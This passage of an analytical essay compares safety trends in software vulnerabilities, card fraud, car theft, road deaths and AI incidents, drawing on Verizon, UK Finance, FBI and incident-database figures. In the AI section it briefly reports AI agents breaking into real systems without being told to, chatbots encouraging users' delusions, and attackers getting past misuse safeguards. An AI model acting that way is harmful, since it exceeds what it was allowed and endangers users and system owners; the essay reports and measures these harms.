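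Verizon's data also shows attackers adapting. Defenders have become better at spotting the hidden remote-control programs that intruders install, and use of those programs fell by 27% in a year in breaches where intruders broke into systems. Over the same period, intruders' use of ordinary remote-support software, the kind a company's own technicians use, grew by 240%. The share of ransomware victims who refused to pay rose from 65% to 69%, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Verizon says this helps explain why ransomware gangs now try to stop a victim's business altogether, which puts more pressure on it to pay.

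No published figures show how much of the harm comes from attackers who adapt and how much from attackers who live off neglect.

### Android's change of language

The best evidence that software can become safer despite attackers comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Many of the most dangerous vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws, mistakes that let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid these mistakes, while newer languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent nearly all of them automatically. In about 2019, Google began shifting new Android code to the newer languages and left most of the old code unchanged.

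Jeffrey Vander Stoep, an engineer at Google, reported the results up to 2022 in *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). He and Alex Rebert updated them in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The last column follows from the other two.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of Android's vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
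| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% | about 160 |
| 2024 (projected) | 36 | 24% | about 115 |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 84% in five years, or about 31% a year. In 2025, according to Vander Stoep, their share fell below 20% for the first time. Google had stopped adding new flaws of this kind, while people kept finding and fixing the old ones. Most of the old code was never repaired or rewritten. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. This is reliability growth, and it happened even though people were deliberately searching for flaws. Researchers had reason to keep looking, since Google pays for reports of serious flaws.

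The move to Rust also reduced accidents. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep reports that Google had to withdraw changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as comparable changes in C++. He also puts the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust code at about a thousandth of that in C and C++.

The rise in other vulnerabilities between 2019 and 2022 looks a little like displacement, with searchers turning to whatever flaws were left. The displacement was only partial, because the implied total still fell by about half between 2019 and 2024, and the remaining flaws were generally less severe. A stronger objection is that these figures count flaws, and most of the people who found them were not criminals. Nobody has shown that Android users lost less money because the number of flaws fell. Someone who can no longer take over a phone through a memory flaw can still ring its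 owner and pretend to be the bank. The Android figures therefore contradict the attacker claim for one method of attack, but not for the total harm attackers do.

Few other organisations have done enough of what Google did to see the same result. In Verizon's data, 89% of organisations had at least one exploited memory-safety flaw to patch, 30 years after a famous article explained how to exploit such flaws.

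### Does AI bug-finding favour defenders or attackers?

AI systems became good at finding vulnerabilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that developers had so far repaired fewer than 1% of them. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders cannot easily check the flaws it could not yet disclose. Verizon's researchers had written most of their report by February, but they went back to warn readers to expect many patches.

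A tool that finds flaws faster does not obviously favor attackers or defenders. In Anderson's symmetrical model, where both sides search in the same way, a tool that speeds up both does not change the balance between them. Defenders can search their code before they release it, but attackers need only one flaw, and defenders must find that flaw, write a repair and get everyone to install it. If AI speeds up finding flaws but not repairing them, the outcome depends on how fast repairs are written and installed.

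Repairs were getting slower before the new models arrived. In 2025 organisations fully patched only 26% of their known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 such vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11. Verizon found that in every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% were still open after a week, however much organisations had invested in the meantime, and wonders whether this is close to the limit of what they can do. Software developers are slower still. Even those with mature processes typically took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the most common categories that they found in their own code.

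These delays matter more if attackers speed up. Suppose that a typical organisation takes 43 days to install a repair, and that attackers take 30 days to work out how to use the flaw the repair reveals. The organisation is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' 30 days to one, it is exposed for 42 days, more than three times as long. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is already cutting attack times from months to hours.

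The report's own measurements show less than that. Attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20%, and vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords. But the data stop in November 2025, so models from 2026 cannot explain the increase. Verizon also studied 793 people whom Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and February 2026 for using its Claude models in attacks. The typical person sought help with about 15 techniques, nearly all of them well known. Under 2.5% of the techniques were rare, and Anthropic put fewer than 1% of the people in its two highest risk categories. These people used AI for phishing more than for any other way of getting in, yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. As of early 2026, AI was mostly helping attackers use familiar methods more easily, and many defenders still fail to stop those methods.

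The advantage probably differs by type of software. A company that runs its own service, or can update every customer's browser overnight, can use AI to find and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it, so more searching means fewer flaws, as it did for Android. For a hospital or water utility that must test each patch and schedule time to install it, the same searching produces a longer list of repairs, and attackers can learn from each one where to look.

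## Does the rule hold in other industries?

Payment cards are a better test of the attacker claim than software. Criminals have attacked them for decades, often remotely, and British figures for losses per pound spent go back to 1991. Road and workplace deaths, which are rarely deliberate, can test the accident claim.

### Card fraud per pound spent

Fraud took about 33p of every £100 spent on British cards in 1991 and takes less than 6p now.

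| Year | Card fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 32.9p |
| 2000 | 14.5p |
| 2004 | 14.1p |
| 2006 | 9.5p |
| 2008 | 12.4p |
| 2011 | 5.9p |
| 2015 | 8.4p |
| 2018 | 8.4p |
| 2025 | 5.7p |

The figures up to 2000 come from Levi and Handley's *Criminal Justice and the Future of Payment Card Fraud* (2002), and those for 2004 and 2006 from the trade magazine Professional Security. The rest come from two reports by the banks' trade body, UK Finance: *Fraud the Facts 2019* and *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. The last figure's date may be a year out, because the newer report lists the ratios for 2015–2018 one year later than the older one. The older report must be right about 2018, because that year's £671.4 million of fraud on £800 billion of spending comes to 8.4p per £100.

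The rate fell 83% in total, or about 5% a year, a little less than the 7% a year for the risk of death in air travel. Nearly all of the fall happened by 2011. Since then the rate has risen and fallen back to its 2011 level.

In the early 1990s, shops began checking more cards electronically with the bank before accepting them, and the industry circulated lists of stolen cards. Annual losses halved, from around £165 million to £83 million in 1995, even though people were using their cards more. Criminals then moved to methods the checks did not catch. By 2000, according to Levi and Handley, losses from counterfeit cards were more than 22 times their 1991 level. Losses from remote fraud, in which a thief uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, were 142 times higher, though from a tiny base.

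The next big defence was chip and PIN, which became mandatory in Britain in 2005. A chip is harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and a thief who steals the card also needs the customer's PIN. *Card fraud up by a quarter* (2008) reports that losses on face-to-face purchases in British shops fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But criminals could still copy the stripe and use the counterfeit in countries without chip readers, and fraud abroad rose 77% in 2007 alone. Remote fraud also grew 29% in a year, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005). The overall rate went back up from 9.5p in 2006 to 12.4p in 2008.

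Losses from counterfeit British cards fell sharply only after the cards had carried chips for years. They went from £169.8 million in 2008 to £42.1 million in 2012, and were £4.7 million in 2025. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, dates the fall from 2009. The industry attributed it to the spread of chip readers abroad, which left thieves with fewer places to use copied cards.

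Remote fraud has been harder to stop. Losses fell by a third between 2008 and 2011, after banks introduced a password at online checkouts, then more than doubled to £506.4 million in 2018. New rules from 2019 required a second check on many online payments, such as a code sent by text message. Losses fell to £360.5 million in 2023 but rose to £423.5 million in 2025, and UK Finance says criminals now persuade customers to give them the codes.

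It is easier to predict that blocked criminals will do something else than to predict what they will do. In 2002 Levi and Handley reported an industry forecast that card fraud would reach about £450 million a year by 2005. Losses in the first half of 2005 were £219.4 million, or about £440 million a year, so the total was almost right. In the same forecast, remote fraud fell steadily after 2003, but actual remote fraud rose until 2008. The nearly correct total could have been luck.

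Card spending growing faster than the number of thieves probably explains part of the long decline in the fraud rate. Spending grew about twentyfold between 1991 and 2025, judging by the losses and the loss rates. But total losses also fell, by half in the early 1990s and again from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011, according to Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* (2013). Growth in spending can't explain those falls, so defenders were winning in those years.

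Over the last decade, bank fraud has been closer to a Red Queen race, in which defenders must keep improving just to hold losses steady. Banks report both the attempted fraud they stopped and the fraud that got through, so we can put their figures directly into the harm equation.

| Card fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | £1,604 million | £1,928 million | +20% |
| Share that got through | 39% | 31% | −20% |
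| Lost | £618 million | £595 million | −4% |

The two changes nearly cancel out (1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96). Attempts have also become smaller and more numerous. The number of cards defrauded rose from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while the average loss in remote fraud fell from £300 to £132. Prices rose by more than a third over the same years, so criminals' takings from cards have fallen in real terms. The figures for attempted fraud depend on the banks' estimates of how much they prevented.

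### Losses outside the card figures

A thief who cannot use a card can persuade its owner to send the money instead. Banks call this authorised push payment fraud. A victim might pay a fake seller or investment fund, or a caller who pretends to be from the bank. Losses rose 37%, from £420.7 million in 2020, when comparable records begin, to £576.4 million in 2025. They now almost equal losses from card fraud. Over the same period, fraud that the account holder did not authorise fell by 10%.

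This looks like displacement, but the figures cannot show whether the same criminals changed methods. Levi and Handley mention research suggesting that each type of card fraud needs its own skills and contacts, which makes switching difficult.

Even so, the displacement was smaller than the original gain. If all £1.28 billion of payment fraud that UK Finance counted in 2025 were measured against card spending, the rate would be about 12p per £100, a little over a third of the 1991 rate for card fraud alone. The Cambridge researchers' *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019) reports a milder version of the same pattern for payments in general, with fraud doubling in seven years but falling slightly as a share of the value of payments.

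The main doubt is that the industry's figures leave out losses when a bank decides that a customer was careless and refuses a refund. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that the terms for the online checkout passwords made customers liable for purchases that used them, which could account for part of the fall in recorded fraud after 2008. In the first half of 2012, customers made 483,666 complaints about disputed charges. UK Finance, using the industry's own figures, later reported that over 98% of unauthorised card fraud cases were refunded. If that was also true earlier, the omission is small.

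### Car theft

Since 1998, every new car sold in the European Union has had to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless it receives the right code from the owner's key. A thief can no longer drive off by connecting wires under the dashboard. The rule applied by date of manufacture, so researchers could compare cars of the same model made before and after it took effect.

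*The engine immobiliser* (2016) estimates that immobilisers cut car theft by a net 40%, after allowing for the extra thefts of cars without them as thieves turned to older models. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, a total of €1,700. An earlier version of the study, *The engine immobilizer*, estimated an average fall of 50% in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008.

Displacement to older cars was also temporary. Some of the unprotected cars went to the scrapyard each year, so the supply of easy targets shrank without anyone having to repair them. But old software can stay in use until its owner replaces it.

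Manufacturers later made cars easier to steal again by letting many newer models unlock and start when they sense the key nearby. One thief holds a radio device near the owner's front door, where the key is usually lying, and relays the key's signal to an accomplice at the car. The immobiliser still works as designed, since it gets the right code from the right key. Police in England and Wales recorded about 300,000 vehicle thefts a year in the early 2000s, about 75,000 in 2013–14 and about 130,000 in 2022–23. Keyless theft is one reason for the rebound, but thieves also use other methods, and the police figures do not separate them well. More than half of the original decline has lasted, even though there are now more cars on the road.

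Thieves also never lost interest in the old method. In the United States, where no such rule applied, Hyundai and Kia sold many models without immobilisers until about 2021. When videos showing how to start them spread on social media, thefts of those models rose sharply.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Card fraud and car theft both show partial displacement, in which some of the crime moves elsewhere. Criminologists usually find the same. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting or cameras to make a particular crime harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. Where crime did move, less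 moved, on average, than was prevented.

Clarke and Weisburd suggest in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that a measure can reduce crime it does not target because offenders do not know how far the extra risk extends and overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. For example, a burglar who hears about new cameras on one street may also avoid the next street.

There are several reasons not to apply these percentages directly to computer crime. Reviewers coded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a loose standard, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the numbers as a general guide. About half of the more than 200 evaluations did not look for side effects. Evaluators also mostly look near the original target, so they would miss a criminal who moved to another city or took up a different kind of crime. A criminal on the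 internet is not tied to a neighbourhood and can try a thousand accounts in an evening to find out which ones the new defence protects, so the uncertainty that makes a burglar stay away would not last long.

The review is still strong evidence that not every blocked crime happens somewhere else instead. By its results, the aviation studies, which found that other attacks rose by about as much as hijackings fell, are at the pessimistic end of the research.

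### Accidents that stopped becoming rarer

American roads are the clearest case of harm that stopped falling even though there was no attacker. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 5.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1966 and 1.10 in 2011, a fall of about 3.5% a year. The rate was still about 1.1 in 2019, rose to nearly 1.4 during the pandemic and was 1.26 in 2023. Estimates for most of 2025 put it back near 1.1. If the earlier decline had continued, the 2023 rate would have been about 0.72, and that year's death toll of about 41,000 would have been lower by roughly 17,000.

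Drivers adapt to their surroundings. They look at phones and may drive faster in a car that feels safe, but unlike attackers, they are not looking for ways to defeat its safety features. Pedestrian deaths account for much of the deterioration, rising from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Researchers disagree about how much to blame phones, larger vehicles, speed and road design. Phones alone cannot be the cause, because other rich countries have them too, and their road deaths per person mostly kept falling in the 2010s.

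Workplaces are another case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to record every fatal injury at work in the United States. The rate fell from 4.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2006 to 3.5 in 2009, then stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 through 2023, when it was again 3.5. More than a third of these deaths involve transport, so the case isn't quite independent of the roads. Attackers also kill several hundred workers a year, but these killings are a little under a tenth of the total, too few to hide a large fall in accidents.

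These two cases seem to refute the strong form of the accident claim, that experience reduces accidents by itself. Both have good records, enormous exposure and almost no attackers, yet safety in both has been flat for more than a decade. The plateau has not lasted several decades, however, and road deaths fell for 45 years before it. Somebody also has to act on the experience. With that condition, the claim is more plausible but harder to refute, so a forecaster who relies on it should name in advance who will do so.

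### Other differences between the industries

If attackers do not fully explain which records improve, the speed at which products change may be part of the explanation. New products create openings for crime. Fraud through mobile banking apps grew from £5.7 million in 2016 to £49 million in 2024 as customers moved to them, and keyless entry gave car thieves a similar opening. But safety can improve even when a product changes quickly. Between 2001 and 2008 remote card fraud rose 243% while online shopping rose 524%, according to Electronic Payments International, so fraud per pound of online shopping fell by roughly 45% (a rough comparison, because remote fraud includes phone and mail orders). American roads changed far more slowly than online shopping did, yet their death rate stalled, so product change explains temporary rises better than it explains flat records.

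Another possible explanation is whether failures are visible and whether anyone investigates them. Card fraud appears on a bank statement, a missing car is hard to overlook, and the record on both improved. Data breaches are easier to hide, which helps explain software's record. Visibility is not enough, though. The American government records every fatal road crash and every death at work, but the follow-up is mostly different from aviation's. Police at a road crash want to know which driver broke the law, while air accident investigators ask what would have prevented the crash.

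The record of card fraud best fits the explanation that security depends on who pays for the failures. Chip and PIN cost £1–2 billion and protected purchases in shops, where fraud losses tended to fall on banks. Remote fraud was already more than half of the total in 2012, but comparatively little had been invested in preventing it. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that this was because the losses were spread across many separate merchants. Counterfeit fraud has since almost vanished, while remote fraud is higher than in 2008, even though the same criminals had access to both. Issuers' own choices also mattered. Levi and Handley found that the credit-card issuer with the most fraud per card had about 21 times as much as the one with the least.

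Britain has recently tested this explanation on bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks must refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost (Which?, *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*). In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules cover, yet total losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025. Losses fell to their lowest since 2020 in most of the scams that redirect a genuine payment, which banks can catch by checking that the name matches the account. But they reached records in fake sales, investments and romances, where the victim pays the person they meant to pay. UK Finance, which represents the banks, argues that social media companies should share the cost, since 66% of cases begin online. This is reasonable, because making a party pay works when it can also fix the problem, and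 a bank cannot take down an advertisement on somebody else's website. One year is too short to judge the rules, because victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened.

### The cases compared

The table covers these cases and those from aviation, war and software. It includes roadside bombs and business surveys, although neither has a proper measure of exposure.

| Case | Adaptive attacker? | Harm per unit of exposure | Main qualification |
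|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | No | Fell | The US decline paused in the 1990s |
| Data-centre outages | Mostly no | Fell | Serious outages level lately |
| US road deaths | No | Level since 2011 | Fell for 45 years before |
| US workplace deaths | Mostly no | Level since 2009 | Over a third involve transport |
| Hijackings | Yes | Fell | Some terrorists probably switched to other attacks |
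| UK card fraud | Yes | Fell | Same in 2025 as in 2011; scams grew |
| Car theft | Yes | Fell | Partial rebound with keyless entry |
| Android memory flaws | Yes, mostly researchers | Number of flaws fell | Harm to users unmeasured |
| Roadside bombs in Iraq | Yes | Casualties level, then fell | Fell when attempts did |
| UK bank-transfer scams | Yes | Losses rose | Short series, no measure of use |
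| Attacks on UK businesses | Yes | No clear trend | Depends on what firms notice |

The cases in the table show that a safety record can stay flat without an adaptive attacker and can improve despite one. Some cases were included because they looked like exceptions, so the table can't be used to estimate success rates. But the cases do rule out the simple rule that accidents always decline and attacks never do.

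The defenders who won usually removed a whole method of attack. Immobilisers stopped hot-wiring, the modified rear door stopped parachute hijackings, and newer programming languages prevented most memory flaws in new Android code. The attackers also had few good substitutes. With chip and PIN, for example, counterfeiting collapsed only when thieves had few countries left where a copied stripe would work.

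Governments ordered passenger screening and immobilisers, banks replaced their customers' cards, and Google chose the language for its own code, so adoption did not depend on each potential victim deciding to act. This is the clearest contrast with ordinary software, where a fix protects only the organisations that install it.

It is harder to find cases where attackers stand to lose more than they gain. Hijackers did after 1972, because they could expect prison. Card thieves mostly do not, and British card fraud has settled at a level where criminals commit twice as many thefts as before for less money. The weakest defences, such as codes sent by text, relied on the customer's judgement. A code can prove that the customer's phone was involved, but not that the customer understood what the payment was for.

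## How much of the harm AI has caused so far is misuse, and is misuse harder to reduce?

About half of recorded AI incidents are deliberate, mostly fraud, impersonation and fake images, and that share has risen every year since 2021. But this is a share of news reports, and it changes when incidents are weighted by deaths or money. Safeguards against misuse have become much harder to defeat in some tests, yet skilled attackers still get past them.

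### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. According to Stanford HAI, this process produces better records than automatic collection, but it is slow and biased towards English-language media and prominent cases.

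The editors combine all the news reports of one event into a single entry, so entries can represent very different amounts of harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, a rate of about 160,000 a day. Under the editors' rule, the whole episode could count as one incident, the same as a lawyer filing a brief with an invented citation.

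The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor, which uses software to collect news in many languages and sort the events. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. It also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not, such as the funding of AI-enabled weapons that nobody has yet used.

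The OECD's incident monitor cannot show how much harm comes from misuse. The OECD defines an incident as harm from the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system, which puts misuse and malfunction in the same category. Users can filter the results by industry, type of harm or the system's degree of autonomy, but not by intent.

Most of what is known about intent comes from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how the tracker uses a language model to read the reports behind 1,600 entries in the AI Incident Database and label each entry by cause, type of risk and severity. The database's options for intent are intentional, unintentional and other. Because the tracker relabels the same entries, its results do not independently confirm those of the database.

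### Incidents by intent

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents are intentional. The largest of its seven categories is "malicious actors", which is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The second largest covers failures and limitations of AI systems. The share of intentional incidents and the share caused by people rather than AI systems both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

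The share of AI incidents that involve malicious actors seems to have grown a lot. Booth reports that these incidents have increased eightfold since 2022. Total incidents in the database grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 55% in 2025, or roughly three and a half times overall, so the remaining incidents must have grown much less than that.

A recent batch of entries gives a similar share. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. He did not sort them by intent, so the last column below is based on a rough reading of their titles.

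| Group | Incidents | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Mostly deliberate |
| Political influence | 25 | Mostly deliberate |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | Mostly deliberate |
| Other fake media, privacy and reputation | 12 | Mostly deliberate |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and policy documents | 19 | Mostly accidental |
| Driverless cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Mostly accidental |
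| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | Mixed |
| AI agents and cyber security | 11 | Mixed |
| Decisions by police, armies and other institutions | 8 | Mixed |
| Prices, hiring and layoffs | 5 | Mixed |

On this reading, 51% of the incidents were mostly deliberate, 25% mostly accidental and 24% mixed. But the editors' choices affect the numbers. Atherton noticed fake election videos from Kosovo and searched for earlier ones, adding 15 entries, all in the deliberate groups. Without them, the deliberate share would be 46%. He also added a cluster of driverless-car incidents. He warns that the groups do not measure how often each kind of harm happens.

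The pace of additions is just as unreliable. The count rose from 109 incidents in the previous batch, from February to April, to 148, but part of the increase came from working through older reports. Several incidents involving AI agents in late July missed the cutoff. Incidents in which agents broke into real systems without being told to are also hard to classify by intent.

"Intentional" is also a broader term than misuse. The tracker uses it for harm that someone could expect from pursuing a goal. That might include a landlord using software to push up rents, although the software is doing what it was sold to do. It can also be unclear whether a user's behavior counts as misuse. Qi and colleagues point out that casual users sometimes feed hostile inputs to an AI system out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

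It is unclear how often the labels are wrong. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts classified ten incidents and then agreed on a joint answer for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the labels for cause, which include intent, every model agreed with the joint answers more often than the two experts had agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the sample is so small that a model that got all ten right could still be wrong on about a quarter of incidents overall.

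But random mistakes would not explain the rising trend. If the model mislabeled 20% of intentional incidents and 20% of unintentional ones, a rise in the true share of intentional incidents from 30% to 50% would be measured as a smaller rise, from 38% to 50%.

### Weighting by severity

The tracker also rates the severity of each incident, but the experts agreed least on these ratings. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A share of misuse weighted by severity would therefore also be uncertain.

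Deaths are easier to count, and they give a different picture from the number of incidents because most deaths in the May–July batch are outside the fraud group. They include killings in Florida and Maine in which the suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT, a fatal crash in Texas in which the driver reportedly blamed a driver-assistance system, and suicides. The batch also includes a deadly American air strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

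Most of these cases are hard to classify. A killer who asks a chatbot for advice is misusing it, while a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions is malfunctioning, even if it was built to be agreeable. The school strike may be as ambiguous as the mistaken shootdowns of airliners. It is also uncertain how much the AI system contributed in each case.

One accident in the batch could account for more deaths than all the rest combined. Google's earthquake alert system underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died in Turkey. If proper warnings would have saved even 1% of them, the failure led to more than 500 deaths. Nobody knows how many they would have saved, and the number could be close to zero because many people had only seconds to get out. The share of deaths due to misuse therefore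 depends heavily on a guess about this number.

### AI-related fraud

Financial loss is the only measure that has an official source. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims, and its 2025 figures are the first to separate out AI, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses across all internet crime.

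AI therefore featured in 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. The average loss was about $40,000 for AI-related complaints and $21,000 for all complaints. Investment fraud explains much of the difference, since it accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses and tends to cost victims a lot whether or not AI is involved.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum, because the FBI attributes less than 8% of investment-fraud losses to AI. A victim who doesn't realise that a voice on the phone was computer-generated will not mention it. If AI had played a part in a quarter of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, the AI-related share would be about $2.2 billion.

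The $893 million figure could also be too high. Some victims mention AI because the fraudster promised them profits from an AI trading program, which may not have existed. Many victims would also have lost money without AI, because fraudsters were impersonating banks and lovers long before AI could generate fake faces. The figure measures losses from fraud in which AI came up, and the amount that AI added could be smaller or larger.

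The FBI has only one year of AI figures, so they can't show a trend yet. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also gives losses by type of fraud for earlier years, and AI tools that produce convincing text, speech and images became widely available over the same period.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4,570 million | $8,649 million | +89% |
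| Impersonating government officials | $394 million | $798 million | +102% |
| Romance and similar scams | $653 million | $929 million | +42% |
| Card and cheque fraud | $174 million | $283 million | +63% |
| Business email compromise | $2,947 million | $3,047 million | +3% |

If AI were driving the growth, losses should have risen most where AI helps most, but the figures only partly fit this. Losses from criminals impersonating officials, which voice cloning makes easier, doubled. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment, ought to be an ideal use for a tool that writes fluent, personal emails. But losses from it barely changed, and fell after adjusting for inflation. Losses from card and cheque fraud, where AI has a less obvious role, grew by 63%.

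Phishing complaints fell 36% from 2023 to 2025, while losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to $1,127. In the harm equation, reported attempts fell and the damage per success rose. AI could explain this if it lets criminals write fewer but more convincing messages, but so could a change in which victims complain. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, total complaints rose from 859,532 in 2024 to more than a million, so more reporting may account for some of the increase in other kinds of fraud.

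Weighting by money also understates some of the worst misuse. People aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints in 2025, with total losses of $126,391, or about $356 each. That total is about the same as the losses from three average AI-related complaints. The most common complaint from this age group, AI-related or not, was extortion, which often involves sexual images.

### Harm that nobody records

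No agency adds up the cost of AI's mistakes as the FBI does for fraud. Most of these mistakes are too small for anyone to report, such as a wrong date in a summary or a faulty line of code that takes an hour to find. Together they could still cost more than the AI-related fraud the FBI records. By mid-2025 ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day. If, for illustration, 1% of the answers contained an error that wasted one minute of the user's time, users would lose about 150 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is $3 billion, more than three times the FBI's figure for AI-related fraud. If 0.1% of the answers contained such an error, the loss would be a third of the FBI's figure.

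Companies also keep many failures to themselves. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024, but half of those had three to five incidents, up from 30%. If that pattern is typical, incidents have increased while the number of firms having them has stayed level. The survey's definition of an incident covers both misuse and malfunction.

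New laws will not fill the gap soon. Booth notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI require developers to report only the most serious incidents. Records of misuse are incomplete too. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an AI system whose developer nobody has identified, so those developers cannot learn from the failures. This often happens because a scam spreads on a social network and the reports name only the network.

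These gaps are probably larger for malfunctions than for misuse, because fraud victims have a reason to complain and the press is more likely to cover a crime than a wrong answer. Misuse could therefore account for well under half of all cases. Nobody has the data to say whether misuse or malfunction has caused more total harm.

### Driverless cars

Companies know how far their driverless cars travel and must report crashes to American regulators, so crashes per mile are the best available measure of malfunction per unit of use. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) counted crashes on driverless trips by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same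 distance, using police records from the same areas and adjusting for where Waymo's cars drive.

Waymo's crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 85% less frequent than the human benchmark. The uncertainty range was 39% to 99%, because Waymo had only a few such crashes. Waymo's own figures for 96 million miles, up to June 2025, show a 91% reduction in these crashes and an 80% reduction in crashes with any injury.

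Waymo employees wrote the study, although the crash reports they used are public. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough for us to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. At the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths on average over 56.7 million miles, so even zero robotaxi deaths over that distance would prove little.

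The more important problem for the accident claim is that a low crash rate doesn't show that the rate is falling. An earlier Waymo study, covering its first 7.1 million miles without a driver, found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The later figure of 80% doesn't mean the cars became worse, because Waymo changed both its benchmark and the places where it operates. But there is no sign of steep improvement after the first few million miles. Most of the learning may have happened earlier, in simulation and in tests with a safety driver.

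Self-driving cars also fail in new ways in new places. In 2026, Waymo cars drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, into closed construction zones on freeways, and onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, according to Atherton's list of incidents. These conditions resemble the untested modes that raised the failure rate of telephone switches. Even without an attacker, repairs do not always work the first time. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

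### Errors by language models

Nobody publishes chatbots' errors per use, so the nearest measure is the error rate on a fixed test. Stanford HAI describes one such test, KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions about the difference between knowledge and belief. Researchers gave the same questions to 24 models from different generations.

| Type of question | Errors, models before GPT-4o (May 2024) | Errors, later models |
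|---|---|---|
| Another person's false belief | 21% | 5% |
| The user's own false belief | 47.5% | 37.4% |

Errors fell by about three-quarters on the first type and by a fifth on the second. The second type matters more in ordinary use because users often bring misunderstandings to a chatbot. For example, a patient who wrongly believes a drug is harmless needs the model to correct the mistake.

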